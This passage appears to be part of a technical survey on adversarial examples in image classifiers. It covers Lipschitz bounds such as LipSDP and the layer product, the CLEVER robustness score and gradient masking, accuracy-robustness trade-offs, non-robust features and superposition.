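Proofs for convolutional networks took longer because these networks repeat their weights across the image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proves that adversarial examples exist but does not show how to find them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) shows that one gradient step finds them at the distance ‖x‖/√d when the activation function is a smooth variant of ReLU. Both results fit real image networks poorly. Daniely's bound shrinks as the number of input channels grows, and photographs have only three. Daniely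 and Mehalel assume that the number of channels falls from layer to layer, whereas image networks usually start by expanding three channels into dozens.

All these theorems describe the slope near a given input. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, estimate the steepest slope anywhere. For wide networks with L hidden layers and no added constants, they show that the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is

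√(d · ln(eL)), up to a constant factor.

At a typical input, the slope is about √d in their scaling. The steepest slope anywhere is therefore larger than a typical one by a factor of about √ln(eL), up to a constant. This factor is 1.8 for ten hidden layers and 2.4 for a hundred. If the network has bias terms, their upper bound is looser and grows with √L. When input changes are measured in the ℓ∞ norm, the Lipschitz constant grows in proportion to d.

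The layer-product bound, by contrast, grows rapidly with depth. Each square weight matrix between hidden layers has a spectral norm of about 2.8, so in a network with ten hidden layers these nine matrices alone contribute a factor of more than 11,000. Random networks have adversarial examples because their scores are small compared with an ordinary slope multiplied by the length of the input, not because they have hidden regions steep enough to match that factor.

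It is less clear whether this carries over to trained networks. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones, with the images rescaled to length 28. For most of 1,000 digits, gradient descent found an adversarial example a few units away, whereas the theory for random networks suggests a distance of about one. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear.

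### What training selects

For some simple problems, training leads from these fragile starting points to another fragile network, even though a robust one exists. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved this for two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once such a network fits its training data, gradient flow tends towards the smallest weights that give every training example a fixed score margin. This preference is called an implicit bias because nobody programs it in.

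Suppose there are 100 training inputs in 10,000 dimensions, each of length 100 and all at right angles to one another, and half of them are labelled positive. Any two are about 141 apart, which leaves plenty of room for a robust boundary.

One network that fits the training examples has just two hidden units. One unit adds up evidence from all the positive examples and the other from all the negative ones. The score is the difference between them, scaled to be 1 or −1 on the training inputs. An attacker can move an input slightly towards all 50 examples of the opposite class and away from all 50 of its own class at once. A change of length 10 can reach the boundary.

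A second network has one unit for each training example, and each unit stays at zero until the input is at least halfway aligned with its example. This network gives the training inputs the same scores as the first, but no change shorter than 50 can flip a label. However, the sum of its squared weights is at least 14 times the first network's, even when both networks divide their weights between layers to minimise that sum. A preference for small weights therefore favours the first network, which is more fragile.

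Vardi and colleagues proved that, for nearly perpendicular data, gradient flow leads to networks that are vulnerable to small input changes, even though robust networks that fit the data exist. Montanari and Wu summarise the condition as having at most about √d training examples, where d is the number of values in each input. For a photograph with 150,528 values, that limit is about 388 examples, and ImageNet has more than a million. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, found the same tendency for data that form well-separated clusters, where the vulnerable networks still classified new data well. Both results are about two-layer networks, so they show that implicit bias can cause fragility but not how much it contributes in large image networks.

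### When almost every point is near a boundary

Another group of arguments applies to every classifier, however it is trained. They rely on concentration of measure, which means that in high dimensions, most of the probability lies close to any region whose own probability is not extremely small. Suppose the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, and a classifier assigns a certain label to 1% of them. Whatever the shape of that 1% region, at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of it, and at least 99% lie within 4.65. These distances do not depend on d, but the typical length of an input is √d. With 150,528 dimensions, 4.65 is 1.2% of that length.

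The same holds if the 1% region consists of the classifier's errors. Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used a version of this argument for points on two concentric spheres, where a rule that measures distance from the centre would be perfectly robust. Fawzi and colleagues (2018) and Shafahi and colleagues (2019) between them covered data spread over spheres, balls and cubes, as well as data from certain generative models. Daniely and Schacham note that in such results the vulnerability comes from the distribution of inputs, whereas in their own theorem it comes from the network and occurs for any distribution. They are more interested in cases where a robust classifier exists, because people do the same tasks without being fooled.

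Photographs probably do not meet the assumptions of these arguments. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that images do not fill pixel space, and that their distribution becomes more concentrated as resolution rises, because neighbouring pixels become more alike. Enlarging the CIFAR-10 images, as they did, multiplies the number of dimensions by 64 but adds no new variation, so theorems that need data spread through all the dimensions do not apply to the enlarged images. Montanari and Wu add that concentration explains why adversarial examples are common, but not why a single gradient step finds them so easily.

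The argument is more secure for random noise, because the experimenter can make the noise exactly Gaussian around a real photograph. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used this to connect errors under noise with adversarial examples. Suppose that noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel value causes errors on 1% of the noisy copies of a photograph. Then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, of an error. If the decision boundary is flat near the photograph, the original is also about 0.23 from the boundary. The noise moves a photograph of 150,528 values by about 39, so the nearest error is well over a hundred times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is.

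The same calculation explains why noise of this size caused no errors in Szegedy and colleagues' 100-unit sigmoid network. The adversarial changes for that network had an average length of about 1.6. For noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a flat boundary at that distance is 16 standard deviations away, so the noise would cross it less than once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. Even in a million noisy copies of one digit, we would expect a crossing only if the flat boundary lay within about 0.48 of the original.

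## Do large Lipschitz bounds predict which networks can be fooled?

Szegedy and colleagues bounded the layers of AlexNet one at a time, and many later researchers took large layer norms as a sign of fragility. Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, spell out the chain of reasoning behind this:

large layer norms → large global Lipschitz constant → large local constant near the data → scores that change enough to alter the label.

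They prove that the first two arrows can fail, and the last depends on the score margin as well.

### From layer norms to slopes near the data

A network can have large layer norms and a Lipschitz constant of zero. Suppose the first layer multiplies the first coordinate of a vector by 1,000 and sets the second to zero. After a ReLU, the second layer sets the first coordinate to zero and multiplies the second by 1,000. Each layer has a spectral norm of 1,000, so the layer-product bound is a million, but the output is zero for every input. This example is an extreme case of the misalignment between layers that makes the product too large in ordinary networks.

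A robust network can also have an enormous global constant, because it can be steep in places where there are no images. Liang and Huang prove that if images of different classes are always more than 2ε apart, some network labels every image correctly and keeps the label under any change of size up to ε. They then add a cliff to this network where every coordinate is between 3 and 4. Valid pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker restricted to valid images can't reach the cliff, however steep it is.

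Liang and Huang trained four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 while restraining the layer norms with weight decay, a cap on singular values, or either of two versions of a new penalty. They attacked the networks with AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, and limited perturbations to 1/255 in ℓ∞ norm because robust accuracy was close to zero at 4/255. In the main comparison, the strongest setting of each method lowered robust accuracy on every network, by 2 to 17 percentage points. Milder settings had mixed effects. Capping singular values at 1.5 raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 37.0% to 43.2% but lowered that of a VGG-11 from 60.2% to 54.1%.

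However, the methods did not restrain the norms of the batch normalisation layers, which sometimes exploded during training, apparently to compensate for the smaller norms elsewhere. The layer product may therefore have fallen much less than the restrained norms did. This makes the experiment a poor test of shrinking the Lipschitz constant, though it fairly tests the effect of shrinking the norms of convolutional and fully connected layers.

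Liang and Huang made a more telling comparison by training the same four architectures with three kinds of adversarial training, which made them far more robust at a budget of 8/255. The adversarially trained networks had layer norms about as large as those of the ordinary networks, and clearly larger for two of the architectures. Ranking the networks by layer norm would therefore have shown nothing about which were easy to fool, or would have put them in the wrong order.

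### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

Computing the Lipschitz constant itself would avoid the first of these problems. Near any one input, a ReLU network acts as a single matrix, with some hidden units on and the rest off. With one hidden layer and weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the slope at an input is the spectral norm of

W₂ D W₁,

where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. The Lipschitz constant is the largest of these norms over all the on/off patterns that some input can produce. A hundred hidden units have up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰.

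Scaman and Virmaux proved that finding this largest norm is NP-hard. They started from the known NP-hard problem of choosing a vector σ, with entries between 0 and 1, that maximizes σᵀHσ for a given positive definite matrix H. If H is written as W₁W₁ᵀ and W₂ is a row of ones, the squared slope for the pattern σ is σᵀHσ, and the best σ always consists of zeros and ones. A fast method for computing Lipschitz constants would therefore solve the original problem too.

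According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), it is NP-hard to approximate the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network with two hidden layers to within any factor, because doing so would require distinguishing a constant of zero from a positive one, and even that is hard. Any fast upper bound must therefore be very loose for some networks. These results concern worst-case networks, so they leave open how tight a bound can be for a trained network.

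### Bounds from above and below

The layer product is always an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Scaman and Virmaux calculated how loose this bound is in an idealised case where each layer stretches strongly in a single random direction. A ReLU can bring one layer's strongest direction closer to the next layer's only by switching coordinates off, and in a wide layer the best possible overlap is about 1/π. With five weight matrices and four ReLU layers between them, the product is too large by a factor of at least π⁴, or about 97. Their method, SeqLip, corrects for part of this misalignment, one activation layer at a time.

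Bounds for sigmoid networks are loose for another reason. Scaman and Virmaux, like others, gave the sigmoid a Lipschitz constant of 1, but Luo and colleagues point out that the correct value is 1/4. Using 1 inflates the product by a factor of four for each hidden layer.

A tighter upper bound comes from LipSDP, which Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. Compare two inputs, and let Δz be the difference in what enters a hidden unit and Δa the difference in what leaves it. Between any two points, the slope of a ReLU is between 0 and 1, so

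Δa (Δz − Δa) ≥ 0.

LipSDP gives each of these inequalities a weight and looks for the smallest ρ for which the weighted inequalities together imply

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖² ≤ ρ ‖x − x′‖².

Standard software can find the best weights by solving a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem. The value √ρ is then an upper bound on L.

Searching for steep slopes gives a lower bound on L, since L is at least as large as the slope at any input. Gradient ascent cannot guide this search in a ReLU network, because the slope is constant within each linear region and jumps at the edges. Researchers instead compute slopes at data points, at points on a grid, or at inputs chosen by random search.

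A network with one input and two hidden units shows how these methods can disagree:

F(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

For positive x only the first unit is on, and for negative x only the second, so F(x) = x and the true constant is 1. The first weight matrix is the column (1, −1) and the second is the row (1, −1). Each has a spectral norm of √2, so the layer product is 2. LipSDP also gives 2, because it allows each unit any slope between 0 and 1, independently of the other. This includes the impossible case in which both units are on. On the network with 1,000-fold layers, however, LipSDP gives the true constant.

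| Network | True constant | Layer product | LipSDP | Steepest slope found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Two mismatched 1,000-fold layers | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |

The two-unit network also casts doubt on how accurate LipSDP is in practice. Fazlyab and colleagues report that their bounds for MNIST networks almost equal the true constants. As evidence, they compare the bounds with the spectral norm of the product of the weight matrices, which they treat as a lower bound on the true constant. For the two-unit network this norm is 2, twice the true constant, so it is not a lower bound for ReLU networks in general. LipSDP's bound is never below this norm, even when the true constant is, so agreement between the two does not show that either is close to the true constant.

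*Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) found that the most accurate variant of LipSDP, which adds inequalities for pairs of units, can give a value below the true Lipschitz constant, so it is not a valid upper bound. The variants with one weight per unit or per layer do not have this error.

On small MNIST networks, the LipSDP bound was lower after adversarial training than after ordinary training, so a lower bound did go along with greater robustness. This is compatible with Liang and Huang's finding about layer norms, because a network's Lipschitz constant can be small even when the norms of its layers are large. However, the bound takes much longer to compute for larger networks, from 5 seconds for one hidden layer of 500 units to 12 minutes for one of 3,000. For deep networks, Fazlyab and colleagues bounded short stretches of layers separately and multiplied the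 results, which brings back some of the looseness of the layer product.

Syed and Hu (2025) published *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* when scaling LipSDP to very large networks was still an open problem. They note that the layer product corresponds to one choice of LipSDP's weights, so the best choice never gives a looser bound. They calculate better weights from formulas instead of solving the semidefinite program. The resulting bounds are looser than LipSDP's but improve on earlier bounds of the same kind.

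### How far apart the bounds are

When a network has only two inputs, a fine grid search comes close to finding its steepest slope, so upper bounds can be checked against the result. Scaman and Virmaux trained two-input ReLU networks with 20 units in each hidden layer. In the four-layer network, the steepest slope on the grid was 6.6 and the layer product was 33. In the ten-layer network, the slope was 17 and the product was 19,248, which SeqLip reduced to 2,463. Going from four layers to ten thus multiplied the product by almost 600 but the slope by less than three. Cruder searches of the ten-layer network found smaller slopes than the grid did, at most 10 at the data points and 5.8 in a random search.

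The gap is far wider in large image networks. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, found that the layer product and the steepest slope at the training images differed by about 40 orders of magnitude for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The product was around 10²⁷ even before training. Such a large product is a poor predictor of how easily a network can be fooled, because it mostly reflects the number of layers.

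Khromov and Singh argue that the lower bound is close to the constant that matters in practice, which is the steepest slope on and around the data. They took the 1,000 ImageNet images where a ResNet-18 was steepest and blended them into a million new ones. The slopes at the blends were higher overall, but by less than a factor of two. In a toy problem with two inputs, the steepest slope was 136 at the training points and 144 among a million points spread over the whole input region, while the layer product was 389. The function was steepest near the decision boundary, which ran close to the training points. Tests like these would not find a much steeper slope far from the data, but an attacker who has to stay close to an image could not use it.

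Training makes networks steeper. Khromov and Singh trained fully connected networks on MNIST1D, a small dataset of one-dimensional signals modelled on handwritten digits. In a network 256 units wide, the lower bound grew 63-fold during training and the layer product 66-fold. In a network 65,536 units wide, the lower bound grew 40-fold and the layer product 10-fold. The ratio of the layer product to the lower bound therefore barely changed in the narrow network and fell to a quarter of its starting value in the wide one, although the paper describes the bounds as drifting apart. Some of the growth is probably due to scale, since larger scores can lower the cross-entropy loss, but networks trained with a squared-error loss also became steeper.

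Width has a less regular effect. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes, both bounds rose with width until the network was just large enough to fit its training images, then fell as it grew wider. Test error followed the same pattern, so even the layer product can help compare networks that differ only in width, although its absolute value means little.

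### A robustness score from sampled gradients

If slopes near an image are what matter, one could estimate the local Lipschitz constant and divide the score margin by it. This is the idea behind CLEVER, a robustness score whose inventors, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), restate it in *On Extensions of CLEVER*. For an image x and a target class t, let g be the score of the predicted class minus the score of t. Then

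CLEVER score = g(x) / (estimated local Lipschitz constant of g),

up to a maximum of R, the radius of the region around x used for the estimate. With an exact local constant, this would be a certified radius against the label t.

CLEVER estimates the constant by computing the gradient of g at many random points in the region and keeping the largest values. The samples probably don't include the steepest point, so the largest sampled gradient tends to be too small. CLEVER tries to correct for this with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. It fits a distribution with a finite upper limit to the sampled maxima and uses that limit as the constant. If the estimate is still too low, the score is too high and makes the network look more robust than it is.

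Goodfellow (2018) showed in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that the error can be arbitrarily large. His example adds a step to any vulnerable network that rounds each input pixel to one of 256 levels. Ordinary 8-bit images pass through unchanged, so the network is just as easy to fool with them as before. But the rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so nearly every sampled gradient is zero and the network looks perfectly robust. The function's jumps mean it has no finite Lipschitz constant, so CLEVER's theory doesn't cover it, but replacing them with very steep ramps makes the constant finite and hardly changes the samples. Goodfellow stressed that CLEVER only estimates a bound and doesn't guarantee one. He added that rounding errors inside a computer can also set gradients to zero, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

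Weng and colleagues replied that CLEVER is a tool for designers, who know what their own network does to its input. A designer can keep the rounding step when computing the scores but ignore it when computing gradients, a technique that Athalye and colleagues had developed for attacks. Weng and colleagues tested this on 100 ImageNet images with a 121-layer network, using the runner-up class as the target. The average score was 0.142 without a defence, 0.102 with images rounded to 3 bits per colour value and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so the masking steps no longer raised the score. A strong attack on the undefended network needed an average change of 0.206, so the score was at least in the right range, which no layer product would be for a network this deep.

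The reply deals with masking that an evaluator can locate and bypass. Training can also cause masking by flattening the loss around each image, which leaves no separate step to remove. Weng and colleagues expect random sampling to reach beyond these flat regions, and it may often do so, but this is not guaranteed. Because the sample can always miss a few steep points, a CLEVER score cannot certify an image, even when the network has no defence.

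## Must an accurate classifier be sensitive to small changes?

More accurate networks are often easier to fool. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that smaller changes were enough to fool the more accurate ones. Making a network robust can also lower its accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. Its accuracy under attack rose from zero to 42%, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 92% to 80%. On MNIST, training against changes of up to 0.1 raised accuracy under attack from 29% to 95% without reducing accuracy on unaltered images, which stayed above 99%.

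Accuracy and robustness may conflict by nature, or current training methods may simply fail to deliver both.

### A task where the two conflict

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task in which the conflict is provable. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input consists of one strong feature and d weak ones:

- the strong feature equals y with probability p (say 95%) and −y otherwise;
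- each weak feature follows a Gaussian distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

When d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

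An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature's mean from ηy to −ηy. The weak features then look exactly like those of the other class, and the averaging classifier is almost always wrong. The strong feature keeps its sign, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn 1 into −1.

No other classifier avoids the problem. Let A be a classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs whose strong feature is right, and B its error rate on those whose strong feature is wrong. Its ordinary error is pA + (1 − p)B. After the attack, an input with a correct strong feature looks just like an unaltered input from the other class with a wrong one. The classifier gives the true label only when it would have made an error on that other input, which has probability B. By the same reasoning, it labels an attacked input with a wrong strong feature correctly with probability A. So

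accuracy under attack = pB + (1 − p)A ≤ p/(1 − p) × (ordinary error),

where the inequality holds because p is at least one half. With p = 95%, accuracy under attack is at most 19 times the ordinary error. A classifier that is 99% accurate therefore keeps at most 19% under attack, while one that uses only the strong feature gets 95% in both cases.

More training data would not help, because the conflict is in the distribution itself. The attack changes each weak feature by only 0.06, but its ℓ2 length over all 10,000 is 0.06 × √10,000 = 6, which is the distance between the centres of the two classes along those features. The attacker is therefore moving the weak features, which carry most of the evidence, all the way to the other class rather than exploiting a badly placed boundary.

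### Images of different classes are far apart

Photographs may not be like this. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances they found. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones.

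| Dataset | Closest pair within the training set | Closest test and training images | Usual attack budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The last two rows leave out a few duplicated or very noisy images. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 54 brightness levels in at least one pixel value, while the attacker may change each value by at most eight.

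As Liang and Huang also proved, such gaps leave room for a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues' proof builds one out of distances. Suppose that images of different classes are always at least 2r apart. Give class i the score

sᵢ(x) = −(distance from x to the nearest possible image of class i) / r,

and choose the class with the highest score. The proof has three steps:

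1. By the triangle inequality, moving x by some distance changes its distance to any set of images by at most that much. Each score therefore has Lipschitz constant at most 1/r.
2. An image of class y is at distance zero from its own class and at least 2r from every other. Its score for y is 0, and its other scores are at most −2.
3. A change smaller than r lowers the score for y by less than 1 and raises the others by less than 1. The score for y stays above −1 and the others stay below −1, so the label does not change.

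If the CIFAR-10 gap of 0.212 held for all possible images of its classes, r would be 0.106 and each score's Lipschitz constant would be about 9.4. The classifier would make no errors and would resist changes of up to 27 brightness levels, more than three times the usual budget. The theorem does not apply to Tsipras and colleagues' task, because Gaussian features have no gap between the classes. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

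### Why a robust classifier may be hard to learn

The classifier in the proof requires every possible image of every class. With only training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier and loses its guarantee, because a new photograph of a cat is not at distance zero from the cats in the training set. If the nearest training cat is 0.5 away and the nearest training dog is 0.4 away, the classifier labels the photograph "dog", even if no cat image is within 0.212 of a dog image.

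A gap in a sample also does not prove that there is a gap in the distribution. If 50,000 inputs are drawn from the task with 10,000 weak features, it is practically certain that every pair differs by more than 2 in at least one feature, which is over 30 times the attack budget. This sample would easily pass the separation test, but no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on new inputs from the same source. A classifier could be both on the sample itself only by memorising it.

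Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not settle what is possible for the full distribution, but they argue that near-identical images of different classes must be rare, since the test sets contain almost none. Human vision is perhaps better evidence that a robust classifier exists, although Tsipras and colleagues point out that networks beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using cues that people ignore.

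Even if the gap exists, finding the right classifier may require a huge number of examples. In a bound by Béthune and colleagues, the capacity of 1-Lipschitz classifiers with margin m grows like (1/m)ⁿ, where n is the number of pixel values.

### A low Lipschitz constant is not enough

Yang and colleagues also measured how steep trained networks are near test images. They searched within the attack budget around each image for the largest total change in the scores per unit of ℓ∞ change in the image, and averaged the results over images. The search can miss the steepest point, so the constants below may be too low. The accuracies under attack are from 2020 and used only ten steps of PGD, and stronger attacks would probably lower them.

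| Training on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack (ε = 0.031) | Average local constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.8% | 0% | 426 |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.7% | 21.3% | 29 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26 |
| TRADES, weight 1 | 85.0% | 43.7% | 28 |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13 |

Gradient regularisation penalises steep gradients at the training images. TRADES, a method related to adversarial training, penalises differences between a network's outputs on an image and on an altered copy of it. A weight sets the strength of this penalty.

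Every robust network in the table is far less steep than the standard one, but a low constant did not guarantee robustness. Gradient regularisation and TRADES with weight 1 produced almost the same constant, yet TRADES had twice the accuracy under attack. On Restricted ImageNet, the TRADES network had a higher constant than the gradient-regularised one (2,145 versus 887) but was also more accurate under attack (80% versus 62%). This is probably because a penalty on steepness can shrink the score margins along with the slopes, which leaves the network no more robust.

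The larger problem was that robustness generalised poorly to new images. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood the attack on 93% of training images but on only 44% of test images. For TRADES with weight 6, adding dropout raised accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3% and lowered the constant from 13 to 8, but dropout did not help adversarial training.

### A limit on slope does not limit the boundary

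Béthune and colleagues show that limiting a classifier's slope to make it robust does not rule out complicated decision boundaries. Besides arguing that any network can be rescaled to have Lipschitz constant 1, they give a direct construction for two classes. For any boundary, however jagged, the score is the distance to it, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving the input by some distance cannot change this score by more than that distance, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The size of the score equals the input margin, so the certificate is as large as it can be for that boundary.

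In experiments, a 1-Lipschitz network learned a decision boundary shaped like a nearly fractal snowflake. Another reached 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which it could only have memorised. The slope limit therefore doesn't prevent overfitting or keep the boundary far from the images.

Béthune and colleagues blame the loss for much of the lower accuracy that others had reported for 1-Lipschitz networks. For two classes, the cross-entropy loss on an image with label y = ±1 and score f is

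log(1 + exp(−τyf)),

where τ is a temperature that most software sets to 1. An ordinary network can enlarge its scores until the loss is close to zero, but a 1-Lipschitz network cannot. Suppose the scores are around 0.1. With τ = 1, correcting an error by moving yf from −0.1 to 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.10. Moving an image that is already correct from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers it by 0.09, so training gains almost as much from widening a safe margin as from fixing a mistake. With τ = 100, fixing the mistake lowers the loss by 10 and widening the safe margin by almost nothing.

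A high temperature therefore favours accuracy, and a low one favours large certified radii. At the low extreme, training maximises the network's average certified radius, counting the radius as negative for misclassified inputs. Béthune and colleagues prove that such a classifier does barely better than guessing on some pairs of non-overlapping classes. On CIFAR-10, changing the temperature or margin in the loss traded accuracy against robustness in small 1-Lipschitz networks, the most accurate of which reached 88.2%.

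### Predictive but fragile features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that standard training produces sensitive networks because images contain patterns that predict the label well but that a small change can reverse. These patterns resemble the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' task, and training for accuracy alone does not penalize a network for using them.

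For two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f of the image, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is at least a positive number ρ. It is non-robust if an attacker who can change each image by up to ε can push that average below zero. A useful, non-robust feature must therefore drop by more than ρ on average when the image moves by at most ε, so its Lipschitz constant is greater than ρ/ε. Because of the scaling, the feature is steep relative to how much it varies between images.

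To test whether such features help with real images, the group built a training set that looks mislabelled to people:

1. They trained a standard network on CIFAR-10.
2. They assigned each image a wrong label using a fixed rule, such as the next class in the list.
3. They altered each image slightly so that the network gave it the assigned label.
4. They trained a new network on the altered images with the assigned labels, and tested it on ordinary images with their true labels.

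If the rule turns cats into dogs, the new network trains on pictures of cats labelled "dog", so anything it learns from whiskers and ears will mislead it on the test. It still labelled 43.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. When the wrong labels were chosen at random, so that visible features carried little information about the label, accuracy was 63.3%. On Restricted ImageNet, accuracy was 64.4% with the rule and 87.9% with random labels. The small alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the assigned class.

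The group also rebuilt each training image to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. Standard training on these images produced a substantially robust network, so standard training alone doesn't make networks fragile.

This account explains why adversarial examples transfer between models, since networks trained on the same task will pick up many of the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a relabelled dataset made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Accuracy and robustness can still be compatible when some useful features are fragile. The group describes a task in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but standard training finds a fragile one.

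### Replies to the relabelling experiment

The online journal *Distill* published several replies to this work in 2019. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the alterations might also contain faint traces of robust features. A linear classifier restricted to robust features reached 23.5% on CIFAR-10 after training on the randomly relabelled set, so part of the 63.3% result comes from such leakage. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that appears to be the Restricted ImageNet figure. On the set relabelled by a fixed rule, the same classifier reached 6.8%, which is below chance, so the 43.7% result from that set is the stronger evidence.

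Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that contain no useful features. The attack changes an image step by step to fool one network while keeping ten others correct. At a perturbation size of 8/255, it fooled its target 98.6% of the time. It fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas ordinary PGD did so 52.1% of the time. Networks trained on these examples with the assigned labels classified 2.5% of real test images correctly, compared with 23.7% for networks trained on PGD examples.

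Nakkiran also gave a case where fragility comes purely from overfitting. The task is to tell nearly white images from nearly black ones when 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule withstands ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 training images, including wrong labels. A change of 0.01 then altered its prediction on almost every test image, although the network had been robust after one pass through the data. Nakkiran attributes this to the high Lipschitz constant a function needs to fit a few wrong labels among many correct ones.

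In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) found that a network can also learn from unaltered images whose labels are all wrong, provided the labels are another model's errors. Wallace therefore sees the relabelling experiment as a special case of one network learning from another's mistakes. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply that this works only if the mistakes reflect features that are useful on real images, which is their own hypothesis. They accept Nakkiran's examples but say they never claimed that every adversarial example comes from useful features. They add that adversarial examples that neither transfer nor let a network learn anything strengthen the link between transfer and useful features.

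### Features that share directions

A more recent account looks for the cause in how networks store features. Researchers often model a feature inside a network as a direction in the space of a layer's values. A layer with 20 values has room for only 20 perpendicular directions, but it can store more features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Reading off one feature then also picks up a little of the others:

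reading of feature j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all other features i,

where aᵢ is the activity of feature i and vᵢ its direction. In ordinary images few features are active at once, so the sum stays small. An attacker can activate many features slightly. If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.1 and the attacker raises each by 0.1, they add 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the target's reading. This is the same adding-up of small changes that Goodfellow and colleagues described for pixels, now among features inside the network.

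Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 values and reconstruct them. When features were active less often, the networks packed in more of them, which is called superposition, and generally became easier to attack, except near an arrangement in which features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the packing. They argue that if superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, a trade-off is unavoidable, because a robust network of a given size has to store fewer features.

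Their evidence from real networks is less direct, because nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in them. They used sparse autoencoders, which try to break a layer's values down into many rarely active features. The autoencoders reconstructed these values more accurately in robust ResNet-18s than in ordinary ones, which would make sense if robust networks have less superposition. But the values in a robust network might also be easier to reconstruct because they vary in fewer directions.

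*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) used an artificial task in which the correct label can be recomputed after any change to the input. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks changed its answer without also changing the correct one. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and robust accuracy fell as compression increased. Attacks transferred between networks more often when the networks arranged their features alike. The transfer rate rose from 5% when the data left the arrangement free to 98% when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network.

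They also report that PGD's changes closely matched the direction their theory predicts (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a linear network the best attack follows the gradient whether or not the features overlap.

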